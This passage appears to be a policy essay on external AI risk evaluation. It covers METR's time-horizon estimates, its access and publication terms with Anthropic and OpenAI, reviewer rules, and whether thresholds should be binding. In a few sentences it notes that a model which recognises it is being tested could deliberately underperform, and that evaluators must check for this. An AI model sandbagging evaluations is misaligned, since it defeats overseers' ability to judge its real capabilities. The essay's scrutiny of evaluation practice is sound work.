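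Full risk reports appear every three to six months and may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. A report can therefore be about seven months out of date by the time the next one appears. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow almost fourfold in that time. Separate analyses of individual models are meant to fill this gap, but Anthropic decides whether a new model is dangerous enough to need one.

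Independent time horizons can arrive later still. METR warns that its limited capacity may delay a result until after a model's release. Some leading models came out with no published horizon, because METR had not tested them or its task suite could not measure them reliably. A rule requiring a horizon before release would have delayed those releases until METR had a better suite, and would have put METR under great pressure to produce a number.

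### Access and the right to publish

METR's recent work shows how much the terms can vary.

| Work | What METR could use | The developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Its own tests and OpenAI's assurances | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic's information and 10 business days of testing | Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version |
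| Review of sabotage risk, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could redact the review or block it |
| Review of research automation, November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, and METR did not change its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a developer with a veto could still use it on a later review that it dislikes more. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms in future.

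The November terms were better in this respect because they at least let readers know when evidence was missing. They did not solve the problem, because METR could publish its main conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them.

Anthropic's policy gives full external reviewers more freedom than METR had in October. Reviewers receive almost unredacted sections of the report and may publish anything, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct, except confidential information. They must have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, must approve the choice of reviewers.

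This review is mandatory when a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and is too heavily redacted for outsiders to judge its conclusions. Anthropic must also arrange a review whenever the trust requests one, though that review may be private. Reviewers get the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so Anthropic may act before their findings appear.

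METR staff have contributed to two standards that could make such arrangements more consistent. METR describes STREAM as a list of what developers should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous, so far mainly for chemical and biological risks. It describes AEF-1 as a standard for evaluators' independence, access and transparency. Anthropic's policy still requires a review only after the trust requests one or the company itself finds that a model has crossed the threshold.

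### Binding numbers or overall judgment

A binding number would commit a developer before it knew the consequences, but without one, the people who apply the threshold can also change it. Anthropic revised its research threshold in April 2026, describing the changes as mostly clarifications, and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold had proved hard to define. In November it concluded that it had met the threshold. Both explanations for the revisions are plausible, but outsiders have no good way to tell whether the changes were honest corrections or just convenient for the company.

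The public version of the August risk report described the speed-up as less than a factor of 2, although one private indicator implied 1.97. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. A rule requiring developers to publish the number would have made it obvious how close the estimate was to 2. But a rule that treated 1.97 as safe and 2 as dangerous would be absurd when reasonable analyses of Anthropic's benchmark scores range from 1.1 to 2.9.

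A legal limit based on time horizons would have similar problems. The measured horizon depends on the tasks, the scaffold, the token budget and the treatment of cheating, so a developer could stay under the limit by testing less thoroughly. A model that recognised that it was being tested could underperform. Hardly anyone would defend a particular number of hours as the point where catastrophe becomes possible.

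Overall judgment avoids these traps. In its work on Opus 4.6, for example, METR found the developer's evidence inadequate but reached a sensible conclusion from other sources. But the company that wants to release the model usually makes that judgment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the trust must also approve a risk report if the company justifies going ahead largely by citing risks that competitors already create.

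Time-horizon estimates are more useful for clearing a model than for judging it unsafe. In the invented example, where the alarm level was 25 hours, a regulator could let a developer proceed on the horizon alone if the top of the confidence interval was below that level. Otherwise, the regulator could require a full risk assessment by reviewers whom the developer could not silence. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have passed, with an upper limit of 5 hours 50 minutes, while Opus 4.6, at 66 hours, would have gone to full review. Using the upper limit also removes one reason to test carelessly, since a small or noisy test produces a wide interval and makes the model harder to clear. Evaluators would still have to check for deliberate underperformance and weak elicitation, which can lower the whole interval.
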